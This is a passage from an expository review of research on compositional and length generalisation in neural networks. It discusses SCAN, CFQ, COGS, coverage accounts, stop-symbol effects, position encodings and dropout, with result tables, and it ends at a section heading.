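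The individual rules are the *atoms*. A *compound* is a group of rules applied together, such as the pattern "Who directed …?". Let $p_k$ be the frequency of compound $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its frequency in the test set. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the corresponding frequencies of atom $j$. The compound and atom divergences are

$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}, \qquad D_A = 1 - \sum_j a_j^{0.5}\, b_j^{0.5}.$$

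Atom divergence and compound divergence are both 0 when the training and test sets have identical frequencies and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. In practice, Keysers and colleagues count only a large selection of compounds and give less weight to those that nearly always occur inside the same larger compound.

Here is an example with invented frequencies and four compounds:

| | Test set | Training set A | Training set B |
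|---|---|---|---|
| "Who directed …?" | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| "Did … produce …?" | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| "Who produced …?" | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| "Did … direct …?" | 45% | 5% | 0% |
| Compound divergence from the test set | | 0.15 | 0.87 |

In all three columns, half of the questions use *direct* and half use *produce*, and half begin with *Who*. The atom divergence is therefore 0 in both cases. For training set A, the sum in the compound formula is $2(0.45^{0.1} \times 0.05^{0.9}) + 2(0.05^{0.1} \times 0.45^{0.9}) \approx 0.85$. Removing the last two compounds from training makes their terms 0 and leaves a sum of 0.13.

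The small exponent on the training frequency produces this jump. With exponents of 0.5, training set A would already have a divergence of 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought whether a compound occurs in training matters more than exactly how often it does.

To build a split, their algorithm adds questions one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each one to keep both divergences close to their targets. The hardest splits, called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, have a compound divergence of about 0.7 on both CFQ and SCAN and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. The CFQ training sets contained about 96,000 questions. The table shows mean exact-match accuracy for an LSTM with attention, a Transformer, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly.

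| | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Keysers and colleagues also made splits at intermediate levels of compound divergence, in steps of 0.1. On CFQ, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On SCAN, it stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and the difference in length between training and test examples for 11% to 22%.

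This is consistent with a network that does better the more closely a question resembles those it has seen. It is hard to reconcile with a network that has learned the generating rules, since those rules apply no matter which other rules they are combined with.

These results call for some caution because the MCD splits don't hold length constant, and splits with almost the same divergence can differ greatly in difficulty. Training queries on CFQ were on average only 73% to 84% as long as test queries. All three networks scored between 29% and 37% on one MCD split, so given the averages above, they must have averaged below 14% on the other two. The networks made many of the same errors on the easier split. Most often they left out a condition, such as "female" when asked for a "female Spanish film producer".

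*-CFQ* (2020) extended the dataset and found that larger training sets of the same kind kept reducing errors on new combinations, but that these remained difficult at every size tested.

### Swapping interchangeable fragments

Why would a network extend "around right" to a new verb but fail to build it from "around" and "right"? Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer an explanation based on which fragments the training data show to be interchangeable. They define this for tasks with inputs of fixed length and a single output token:

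1. Take two fragments that can fill the same positions in an input. Look for pairs of training inputs that are identical except that one contains the first fragment and the other contains the second.
2. If there are at least $k$ such pairs, and both inputs in every pair have the same output, the fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent.
3. Draw a link between any two inputs, seen or unseen, that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments.
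4. The coverage of the training set consists of the training inputs and everything that a chain of links connects to them.

The claim is that a learner relying only on such swaps has no basis for its answers outside the coverage. It can succeed within the coverage but may still fail.

Chang and colleagues tested this with random functions. A Transformer read three tokens, and the correct output was $f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$. Two pairs of tokens with the same value of $f_1$ are interchangeable, whatever the third token is. With 50 possible tokens, the network reached high accuracy sooner on test inputs for which more pairs of training examples supported the swap. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at 2%, the rate expected from guessing.

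The 2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because those test inputs required a value of $f_1$ or $f_2$ that never occurred in training, and no learner could have inferred it, since the functions were random. The results inside the coverage are better evidence that Transformers exploit interchangeable fragments. Chang and colleagues also found that the amount of training data needed grew at least as fast as the square of the number of tokens, and that a model with 20 times as many parameters needed no less data.

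### "Jump twice" as a test of the explanation

The definition does not apply directly to SCAN, because "jump" and "walk" never produce the same output. A natural extension is to call two words interchangeable if swapping them changes only the corresponding action. Thousands of training examples then support treating "walk", "run" and "look" as interchangeable, but only the one-word command "jump" supports treating "jump" the same way.

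The near-zero scores suggest that one shared context was not enough for the network to replace "walk" with "jump" in "walk twice" and produce JUMP JUMP. If it needed two, "jump twice" would lie outside the coverage. The sharp rise in scores after a few more "jump" commands also fits this account, because each command adds contexts that "jump" shares with the other verbs.

The explanation also accounts for "turn left". The network can generalise from "turn right twice" to "turn left twice" by replacing *right* with *left*, and thousands of training commands, such as "walk left" and "walk right", support that substitution.

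But the same swap turns "jump around left" into "jump around right", and Loula and colleagues' network got only 2.5% of such commands correct when no verb had appeared with "around right" in training. The network used the link between *left* and *right* in some phrases but not in others, so coverage in this extended sense is not sufficient.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in which whole combinations are interchangeable. Their networks received a list of functions followed by a string of letters and had to output the result of applying the functions in order. Some networks learned to output only the final result, while others also wrote out every intermediate string. The test used new lists of familiar functions.

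In one dataset, each function replaced every letter with another according to a fixed random table, so different lists of functions almost never had the same overall effect. After training on 80% of the possible lists, networks that gave only the final result scored 0% on the remaining lists, even with just two functions, while networks that wrote out the intermediate strings were almost perfect.

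A second dataset used functions such as sorting the letters or returning the most common one. Different lists of functions can have the same effect. For example, sorting the letters before picking the most common one changes nothing. Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test lists that had an equivalent in training. Networks that gave only the final result scored close to zero when no test lists had an equivalent, and roughly 70% to 80% when all of them did.

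Chang and colleagues judge whether fragments of an input are interchangeable within one task, whereas Pruthi and colleagues judge whether complete lists of functions are interchangeable by comparing their overall effect. Both accounts fit the contrast in SCAN. The training data include "turn opposite left", whose output LTURN LTURN is also the correct output for "turn left twice", but no training command in the held-out-verb split produces JUMP JUMP.

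Pruthi and colleagues also measured *module coverage*, how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in testing match those in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions diverged, even for networks that wrote out intermediate results. "Jump" is an extreme case because it never had a neighbour in training. The whole phrase "turn left" didn't either, but "turn" and "left" each had many neighbours separately. A measure that counted only whole phrases would give both commands the same coverage, although networks scored 90% on "turn left" and 1% on "jump".

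Lack of coverage doesn't fully explain the failures, because the networks that wrote out each step succeeded on test lists whose overall effects were equally novel. These networks applied one familiar function at a time. The other networks failed when they had to compute the whole combination at once and no training list had the same effect.

### Practice with new words and more combinations

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2018 that a network might discover general rules if it trained on many learning problems governed by similar rules, an approach known as meta-learning. They used this approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023) to train the Transformer that Goodale and Mascarenhas later re-examined. In each training language, the Transformer had to infer the meanings of words from a few examples and then interpret new combinations.

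The extra information is repeated practice at the problem that "jump" poses. In ordinary SCAN training, word meanings never change, and "jump" is the only verb that appears solely in isolation. A meta-learning network receives feedback across many languages on whether it has combined newly learned words correctly. The failures that Goodale and Mascarenhas found at one and nine repetitions suggest that the network's ability did not extend far beyond what it had practised.

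A larger and more varied set of combinations can also work, at least on some tasks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks by adding up weight matrices. For an input vector $x$, the correct output is

$$y = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Big).$$

Each matrix $\Theta_k$ is one part, and the numbers $z_k$ determine which parts a task uses and how strongly. $\Omega$ is the same for every task, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A standard feedforward network had to predict $y$ from $x$ and a description of the task. The test tasks combined the parts in ways that did not appear in training.

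When each task combined up to three of 16 parts, the networks explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on new combinations. This held for six ways of describing the task, including a sentence and a handful of worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and larger networks did better if they had enough data. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of parts, whereas memorising every task separately would take exponentially more neurons.

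The extra information here is a training set in which every part occurs and no group of parts occurs only in isolation from the rest. SCAN's held-out-verb split breaks that condition by design, so Redhardt and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect a larger network to learn "jump twice" from the same data. They did not test SCAN or CFQ. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which fine-tuning larger pre-trained models on questions and their formal translations generally left accuracy on new combinations unchanged or reduced it.

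### Reinforcement learning on the same benchmarks

Ordinary supervised training rewards a network for predicting each correct token in turn. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) scored complete answers instead. They first used supervised training to teach the task to two pre-trained language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and then applied reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produced eight answers to each question. Training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

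One reward was 1 if the output exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for using the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern. Besides SCAN and CFQ, the experiments used COGS, where the task is to translate sentences into logical formulas, and GeoQuery, where the task is to translate questions about geography into database queries. The table gives accuracy on the harder splits.

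| | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | GeoQuery, new query templates | CFQ, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised only | 69.0% | 81.1% | 50.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama, exact-match reward | 71.5% | 83.9% | 52.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama, partial credit | 70.7% | 82.9% | 52.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen, supervised only | 78.1% | 82.1% | 73.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen, exact-match reward | 79.1% | 83.2% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
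| Qwen, partial credit | 78.8% | 83.2% | 77.9% | 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped everywhere, but usually by only one to three percentage points. The gains were larger on SCAN's length split. Fu and Liu did not test the "jump" split.

The change is bigger in the supervised rows, where Llama scored 81.1% on the MCD splits and Keysers and colleagues' Transformer, which learned from CFQ alone, averaged 17.9%. Llama had also been pre-trained on a vast amount of text, which could have included similar questions and database queries. It may even have included CFQ's own examples, which had been public for years. Pre-training did not help equally on every task. On "turn left", Lake and Baroni's best GRU, with a single layer of 100 hidden units, scored 90.3%, well above both language models, although they picked it from many configurations by its test score.

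Supervised training gives a model the correct sequence, and reinforcement learning added information about which of the model's own complete answers were wrong. It added no new correct outputs, because both rewards compared the model's answers with outputs already used in supervised training. The partial-credit reward also contained information about how each answer divides into parts and patterns, but it did little better than the exact-match reward.

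Fu and Liu found that the supervised models' wrong answers contained more of the three-token sequences common in training than the wrong answers of models trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that familiar output patterns drew the supervised models away from correct answers. On the CFQ split with the largest gain, reinforcement learning with partial credit raised Llama's accuracy on a single attempt from 77.9% to 83.4%. But when the models could try each question up to ten times, the share of questions with at least one correct answer barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.6%. The supervised model could already produce most of the correct answers that reinforcement learning seemed to add, but had ranked wrong answers above them.

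## Longer action sequences: the SCAN length split

Loula and colleagues' network failed on "around right" in commands of ordinary length. Lake and Baroni also tested whether a network could produce longer outputs than any in its training data. They trained it on all 16,990 SCAN commands that need at most 22 actions and tested it on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. One test command, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", takes 25 actions and combines two phrases that appear in training but never together.

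The best network, a GRU with attention and 50 hidden units, got 20.8% of the test commands exactly right. The LSTM that did best across all the experiments got 13.8%. At each step these networks output the most probable action, which can miss a sequence that is more probable as a whole. But for almost every error, the LSTM gave its own answer a higher probability than the correct one, so a better search would have corrected few of the errors.

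Lake and Baroni then made the networks continue to the correct length. The GRU's score rose to 60.2%, but the LSTM's only to 23.6%. Stopping too soon therefore explained much of the GRU's failure but little of the LSTM's. Even with this help, the GRU's accuracy fell from 96% on commands requiring 24 actions to 23% on those requiring 48.

Length alone doesn't easily explain two details of the LSTM's results. Its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions, and the only commands it got right were among the longest, with eight or nine words. Lake and Baroni noted that training outputs of 20 or more actions also came only from commands of eight or nine words. They concluded that the network succeeded where the test most resembled the training data.

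### A construction missing from training

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, point out that the 22-action limit also excludes a whole construction from training. "Walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left thrice" takes 24. The same is true with the other three verbs and with "right". About 80% of the test commands contain one of these eight "thrice" phrases.

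Every part of the test commands also appears in training. The training set includes "walk around left twice", "walk opposite left thrice" and even "turn around left thrice", which takes only 12 actions. A network that had learned what "around" and "thrice" do could combine them with any verb.

SCAN's grammar is small enough to count the test commands exactly.

| Actions | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 33 | 36 | 40 | 48 |
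|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the missing construction | 8 | 192 | 512 | 448 | 384 | 576 | 320 | 256 | 64 | 256 | 128 |
| Without it | 328 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts explain both oddities. Every command with 26 or 27 actions contains the missing construction, but most commands with 24 or 25 do not. The 776 commands without it all have eight or nine words. Of these, the commands with 24 or 25 actions make up 14.9% of the test set, so the LSTM would score about 13.8% if it got nearly all of them right and everything else wrong. The drop after 25 actions may therefore have little to do with length.

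### Training without the stop symbol

Earlier researchers had separated the decision of when to stop from the choice of content only at test time, by forcing the output to the correct length. Newman and colleagues suspected that learning to predict the stop symbol also affects how a network produces content, so they trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether the training sequences ended with a stop symbol.

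Their first task used strings with two kinds of bracket and a limited nesting depth, as in the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings but no deeper. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the right closing bracket more than 80% of the probability it assigned to closing brackets. The score is the average of the accuracies at each distance between a bracket and its partner, so the many short distances do not dominate it. Every LSTM closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths. The table shows median scores on the long strings over five runs.

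| Maximum depth | Training length | Test length | With stop symbol | Without stop symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

The rule for closing brackets is the same in long and short strings, and neither network had to decide where to stop during the test. Training with the stop symbol had therefore damaged the ability to close brackets correctly, which does not depend on that symbol.

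To find out how, Newman and colleagues plotted the LSTMs' hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed clusters, one for each arrangement of open brackets. In the networks trained with a stop symbol, the clusters were stretched into what Newman and colleagues call *length manifolds*. The state moved from one end of a cluster towards the other as the string went on, so it encoded position in the string as well as the open brackets.

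Position helps to predict the stop symbol in this training data. The language allows a string to end whenever all its brackets have closed, but at a maximum depth of 6, every training string ended between characters 184 and 228. In longer strings, the network's states fell beyond the ends of the clusters, and the network no longer moved reliably from one cluster to another.

The networks without a stop symbol still made some errors. Their training strings always ended with every bracket closed, so closing brackets were more common near the end, which gave the networks another clue to position. When Newman and colleagues cut a random number of characters from the end of each training string, the score rose to 1.0 at all three depths.

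A network without a stop symbol has no way to end its output, so it is of little use by itself. For brackets, a small classifier trained on the LSTM's hidden states identified where a string could end with at least 92% accuracy on the long strings. Newman and colleagues found no similarly simple solution for SCAN.

### Length attractors in SCAN

For SCAN, Newman and colleagues also trained an LSTM and a Transformer at a series of cutoffs from 22 actions to 40. Each higher cutoff added more examples of the missing construction to the training data. The table gives median exact-match accuracy over five runs for some of the cutoffs. "Own stop" is the ordinary test. For "Correct length", they blocked the stop symbol and ended the output at the right place.

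| | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, own stop | 16% | 8% | 61% | 64% | 47% | 85% |
| LSTM, correct length | 18% | 46% | 71% | 77% | 81% | 95% |
| LSTM trained without stop symbol, correct length | 61% | 57% | 83% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Transformer, own stop | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, correct length | 53% | 51% | 76% | 57% | 100% | 97% |
| Transformer trained without stop symbol, correct length | 58% | 54% | 82% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

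The Transformer's results at cutoff 36 are the clearest evidence so far that a network can learn a task and still fail a test of it for another reason. Its training data included 2,760 commands with the construction. With the same weights, it scored 0% when it had to predict where to stop and 100% when the test supplied the output length.

Supplying the length fixed only part of the LSTM's problem. At cutoff 36, it raised the score from 47% to 81%, but an LSTM trained without a stop symbol scored 98%. In the LSTM trained with the stop symbol, the hidden state entered one cluster once that symbol became the most probable next token, and it stayed there. Newman and colleagues call this cluster a *length attractor*. Forbidding the stop symbol did not move the hidden state out of the cluster, and the network then repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones.

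The attractor sometimes took effect only after the training limit. When Newman and colleagues fed an LSTM trained at cutoff 22 a correct 48-action answer, its state did not reach the attractor until position 33. They take this as a sign that the network had some ability to continue, which the attractor suppressed.

Some networks scored around 60% at cutoff 22, although the training data contained no example of the missing construction. If the test ends the output at the correct length, a network can keep producing turns and walks until it is cut off, without having learned how many repetitions "thrice" requires. This works whenever the unfamiliar phrase comes last in the output. Such commands, together with the 776 that lack the construction, make up 58.4% of the test set. The networks trained without a stop symbol scored 61% and 58%, and Lake and Baroni's GRU scored 60.2%. At cutoff 24,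 the same calculation gives 54.5%, and the networks scored 57% and 54%.

An example from Newman and colleagues fits this account. To carry out "run around left thrice after jump around right thrice", the network must finish the first unfamiliar phrase at the right time. Their LSTM without a stop symbol circled right only twice, then circled left until the output ended, making four circles instead of three. The account is only approximate, because Lake and Baroni's GRU got 23% of the 48-action commands right, and all of those commands contain the construction twice. Still, most of the gain from supplying the length at this cutoff probably came from networks that repeated an action pattern until the test stopped them, so a score of 60% overstates how well they interpreted the longer commands.

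### Longer sentences in translation

Newman and colleagues also trained networks to translate German into English, using only sentences shorter than 10, 15 or 25 tokens. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For each translation, they looked within seven tokens of the reference length for the stopping point that gave the highest score.

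Training without a stop symbol raised the score on longer sentences in four of the six comparisons and lowered it in two, with changes ranging from −0.2 to +1.3 points. Newman and colleagues suspect that removing the stop symbol hides little about length because real sentences contain many other clues to it. They had already removed the final punctuation because it is one of those clues.

Even with the best stopping point, the LSTM trained on sentences of up to 10 tokens scored about 5 on longer sentences, compared with about 26 on held-out ones. Stopping at the wrong place explains only a small part of that gap. Unlike SCAN's longer commands, longer sentences also differ from short ones in vocabulary and grammar.

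### Relative positions and two cutoffs

Newman and colleagues' Transformers used absolute position encodings built from sine waves, which provide a vector for every position, however large, but the models still failed beyond the training range. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) argue that absolute positions are the main cause of the stopping problem in Transformers. If every training output ends by position 22, a network can learn to stop based on position rather than on whether it has carried out the whole command.

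They replaced absolute positions with relative ones in both the encoder and the decoder, and used three layers instead of two. They also trained versions with absolute positions for comparison. All their networks learned to predict the stop symbol and received no help with the length at test time. The first two rows of the table come from counting SCAN's commands, and the others give median accuracy over five runs.

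| | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training commands with the construction | 0 | 8 | 200 | 712 | 1,160 |
| Share of test commands without it | 19.8% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0% | 4% | 19% | 29% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 12% | 31% | 61% | 100% |
| Universal Transformer, absolute positions | 2% | 5% | 14% | 21% | 26% |
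| Universal Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 12% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

At cutoffs 22 and 24, both networks with relative positions scored almost exactly the share of test commands that lack the construction. The simplest explanation is that they got every command without it right and every command with it wrong. Csordás and colleagues do not report accuracy by type of command, so this is an inference from the totals. If it is correct, the networks trained at cutoff 22 had no trouble with length, because the commands they got right need up to 32 actions.

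The results at cutoff 26 support this. The Universal Transformer with relative positions scored 100% on outputs of up to 48 actions, almost twice the training limit. If the network were generally unable to produce long outputs, raising the limit by four actions could hardly have given it perfect accuracy. But the higher limit also added 712 examples of the missing construction. Length alone was not an obstacle for this network, and about 80% of the test commands at cutoff 22 were hard because they combined parts in a new way.

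The kind of example mattered as well as the number. The eight examples at cutoff 24 are single phrases such as "jump around left thrice". They did not help with longer commands, just as the one-word command "jump" did not help with "jump twice". The 192 examples added at cutoff 25 join such a phrase to a single action, as in "jump around left thrice and walk". The Universal Transformer reached 71% with those examples, although a network that had learned the meaning of "thrice" would not have needed them.

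The absolute-position Transformers show how closely stopping can depend on position. They could apparently exceed the maximum training length by one action but not by three. At a cutoff of 32 actions, the next length in SCAN is 33, which accounts for 36% of the test commands, and the three absolute-position Transformers in the two studies scored 35% or 36%. At cutoffs of 33, 36 and 40, the next lengths are three, four and eight actions longer, and all three models scored 0%.

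Relative positions did not help with new combinations on CFQ. Csordás and colleagues tested four types of Transformer on the splits by Keysers and colleagues, which maximise the difference in combinations between training and test data, and each type averaged 20%. On a CFQ split by output length, accuracy ranged from 57% for the standard Transformer with absolute positions to 81% for the Universal Transformer with relative positions. Most of that gain came from repeating the same layer, since the Universal Transformer scored 77% with absolute positions.

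### Transformers without position encodings

Some ways of encoding relative positions work better than others on longer sequences. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared five designs on ten tasks, including copying, addition and SCAN's length split. For each combination of task and design, they trained a Transformer of about 107 million weights from scratch with three random seeds. On the tasks they generated themselves, training lengths usually went up to 20 and test lengths up to 40.

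These networks were decoder-only, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The designs differ in how position affects the score between the query $q_t$ at position $t$ and the key $k_i$ at position $i$.

| Design | Attention score | Result on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No encoding | $q_t^\top k_i$ | Best overall |
| T5 relative bias | $q_t^\top k_i + b_{t-i}$, with learned numbers $b$ | Close behind |
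| ALiBi | $q_t^\top k_i - m(t-i)$, with a fixed penalty $m$ | Middle |
| Rotary | $q_t^\top R_{i-t}\,k_i$, where $R$ rotates by an angle proportional to distance | Poor |
| Absolute | $q_t^\top k_i$, with a position vector added to each token's vector | Poor |

All five did perfectly or almost perfectly at the training lengths, so a held-out test at those lengths could not have distinguished them. Rotary encoding did only slightly better than absolute encoding, even though it makes the attention score depend on relative distance, so relative distance is not enough by itself. One difference is that T5 uses the same learned number for all distances beyond a threshold, so longer distances need no new value, whereas a rotary network has to handle rotations that never occurred in training.

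It may seem surprising that a Transformer without any position encoding can tell the order of its input. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a decoder-only network can work out positions for itself:

1. Every sequence begins with a special start token. One attention head in the first layer gives equal weight to all the positions it can see, so at position $t$ each weight is $1/t$.
2. The start token contributes a value of 1 and every other token contributes 0. The weighted average at position $t$ is then $1/t$.
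3. The processing step after attention converts $1/t$ into $t$.
4. In later layers, the query at position $t$ contains the pair $(1, -t)$ and the key at position $i$ contains $(i, 1)$. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives $i - t$, which is the relative distance with its sign reversed.

The first step works only because each position sees a different number of tokens. In a network like BERT, where every position sees the whole input, all the averages would be the same. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that step 3 stays accurate beyond the training lengths. The average is 0.05 at position 20 and 0.048 at position 21, and the difference between neighbouring positions keeps shrinking. The attention patterns of the trained networks without encodings most closely resembled those of the T5 design.

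Results were more mixed for models with over a billion weights. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three on 1,024-token sequences of computer code and measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that occur. On one group of files, the rotary model's perplexity rose from 2.1 with 1,024 tokens of context to 252 with 1,400. The model without position encodings stayed at about 2.1 with 1,400 tokens, but its perplexity also rose after about 1,800. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports a similar limit for a model with 1.1 billion weights. Without the encoding, perplexity still rose beyond the training length of 2,048 tokens, but less than it did with the encoding.

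Steady perplexity is also weaker evidence of length generalisation than correct answers on a task. Most words and code can be predicted from the text just before them, so a model can ignore distant tokens and still predict well. Kazemnejad and colleagues point to earlier work that reproduced ALiBi's good perplexity on long texts by hiding all tokens beyond a certain distance. A model limited in this way cannot copy a word from the start of a long list.

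### Overfitting to the training length

The way a network trains can also limit it to the lengths it has seen. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (October 2026), Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues reported that language models can become worse at longer texts as training continues. They trained Transformers with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens and regularly tested them on texts two to four times as long, using RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and using information in long texts.

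With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, performance on longer texts peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then declined. Weight decay is a standard defence against overfitting, but here it sped up the decline. Without it, performance peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but fell to almost half that peak by the end of training at 80,000 steps. Buitrago and Gu had found the same effect of long training in recurrent networks in 2025.

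Dropout, another defence against overfitting, reduced the harm. It sets a random fraction $p$ of a layer's values to zero during training and enlarges the rest to keep the average the same. At test time, it does nothing. Vasylenko and colleagues found that its usual place in a Transformer causes a problem, because the next step divides the values by their overall size. Zeroing some values and enlarging others increases that size, so the division makes the average input to the next layer smaller in training than at test time. The ratio is approximately

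$$\left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the mean square of the values subject to dropout divided by the mean square of all the values entering the division. With $p = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, for example, the average is about 9% smaller in training. Applying dropout after the division removes this mismatch. It still makes the values vary more in training than at test time, and Vasylenko and colleagues designed a variant that largely corrects this as well.

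They then applied these methods to SmolLM3, an existing model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on another billion tokens, using texts no longer than those it had already trained on, about 4,000 tokens each at most. In the retrieval task, the model must find one item in a long text. The table gives scores out of 100, with $p = 0.3$ for all three kinds of dropout.

| | Retrieval, 4K tokens | Retrieval, 8K | Retrieval, 256K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
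|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Neither method | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout in the usual place | 100 | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after the division | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Corrected variant | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The extra training used no texts longer than the original ones, yet it allowed the model to find an item in a text 64 times the training length. This suggests that the model could already retrieve information and that something it had learned about ordinary lengths interfered. The RULER scores support a weaker claim. They still fell by almost two thirds between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and dropout lowered scores by 6 to 9 points at the training length.

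Vasylenko and colleagues also combined dropout with another change. Before the extra training, they replaced SmolLM3's rotary layers with layers that attend only to the most recent 4,000 tokens. The model's other layers already had no position encoding. Replacing the rotary layers alone left retrieval at 0% beyond the training length, but the experiment does not show whether dropout would have worked without the replacement.

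Position encodings cannot explain the whole effect, because dropout also helped Mamba2, a state space model rather than a Transformer. A version with 1.3 billion weights, trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens, scored 0 on retrieval at 16,000 tokens. Further training with dropout after the division raised that score to 100, but it raised the RULER score at the same length only from 0.4 to 13.7.

By contrast, an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues in 2024 found that dropout severely reduced their Transformers' ability to add longer numbers. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute that result to the mismatch between training and testing. Their own comparison gives this explanation some support. The Transformers they trained from scratch did worse on long-text retrieval with dropout in the usual place than with neither method, but much better with dropout after the division.

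## Deeper sentences in COGS: nesting, output format and model selection

SCAN's length split combined longer outputs with a construction missing from training. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a dataset that tests different kinds of novelty separately. A network reads an English sentence and writes its logical form, a notation for who did what to whom. An artificial grammar generates the sentences, but its sentence types account for 70–80% of the sentences in five collections of real English.

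The training sentence "Noah ate the cake on the plate" has this logical form:

`*cake(x_3); *plate(x_6); eat.agent(x_1, Noah) AND eat.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. *Cake* is word 3, so `x_3` stands for the cake, and `x_1` stands for the event of eating. An asterisk marks a noun preceded by *the*. Noah is the agent of the eating, and the cake is its theme, the thing affected. The last part places the cake on the plate.

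The test sentence "The cake on the table burned" uses the same kind of phrase in a new position. "Cake" is now word 1, so the part that places it on the table becomes `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)`. Another part, `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)`, marks the cake as the thing that burned.

### Lexical and structural cases

The training set has 24,155 examples. The harder split has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases, of which 18 are lexical. In a lexical case, a known word appears in a familiar structure but in a role it never had in training. For example, "hedgehog" is a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Some words, such as the name "Paula", appear in training only on their own, like "jump" in SCAN.

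The other three cases are structural, because the structure of the sentence is itself new:

- In the subject case, a phrase such as "on the table" modifies the subject. In training, such phrases modify only objects.
- In the nested-clause case, sentences have 3 to 12 levels of nesting. "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" has three. Training stops at two.
- In the nested-phrase case, the same depths apply to strings of phrases such as "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor", which also has three levels.

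The table gives exact-match accuracy, averaged over five runs. The lexical column is the mean of the 18 cases.

| | Held-out | All 21 cases | Lexical | Subject | Nested clauses | Nested phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 32% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 99% | 16% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer | 96% | 35% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy on the lexical cases varied widely. The Transformer got 99% of passive sentences right for verbs that had appeared in training only in the active, but 0% of sentences whose object was a name that had appeared only on its own. When Kim and Linzen gave 100 training examples of each word being tested instead of one, the Transformer's overall score rose to 63%, but its scores on the structural cases did not change. A Transformer almost five times as large did no better overall.

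On the nested cases, 90.3% of the errors were outputs that stopped too early, much as in SCAN. Length explains more of the Transformer's failure than of the LSTM's. On held-out sentences whose logical forms ran past 95 tokens, the LSTM was 68% accurate and the Transformer 13%. The LSTM could therefore often write a long logical form, yet it scored 2% on nested phrases. In the subject case, the test sentences are no longer than those in training, so length cannot explain the zero scores.

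### Training past a perfect held-out score

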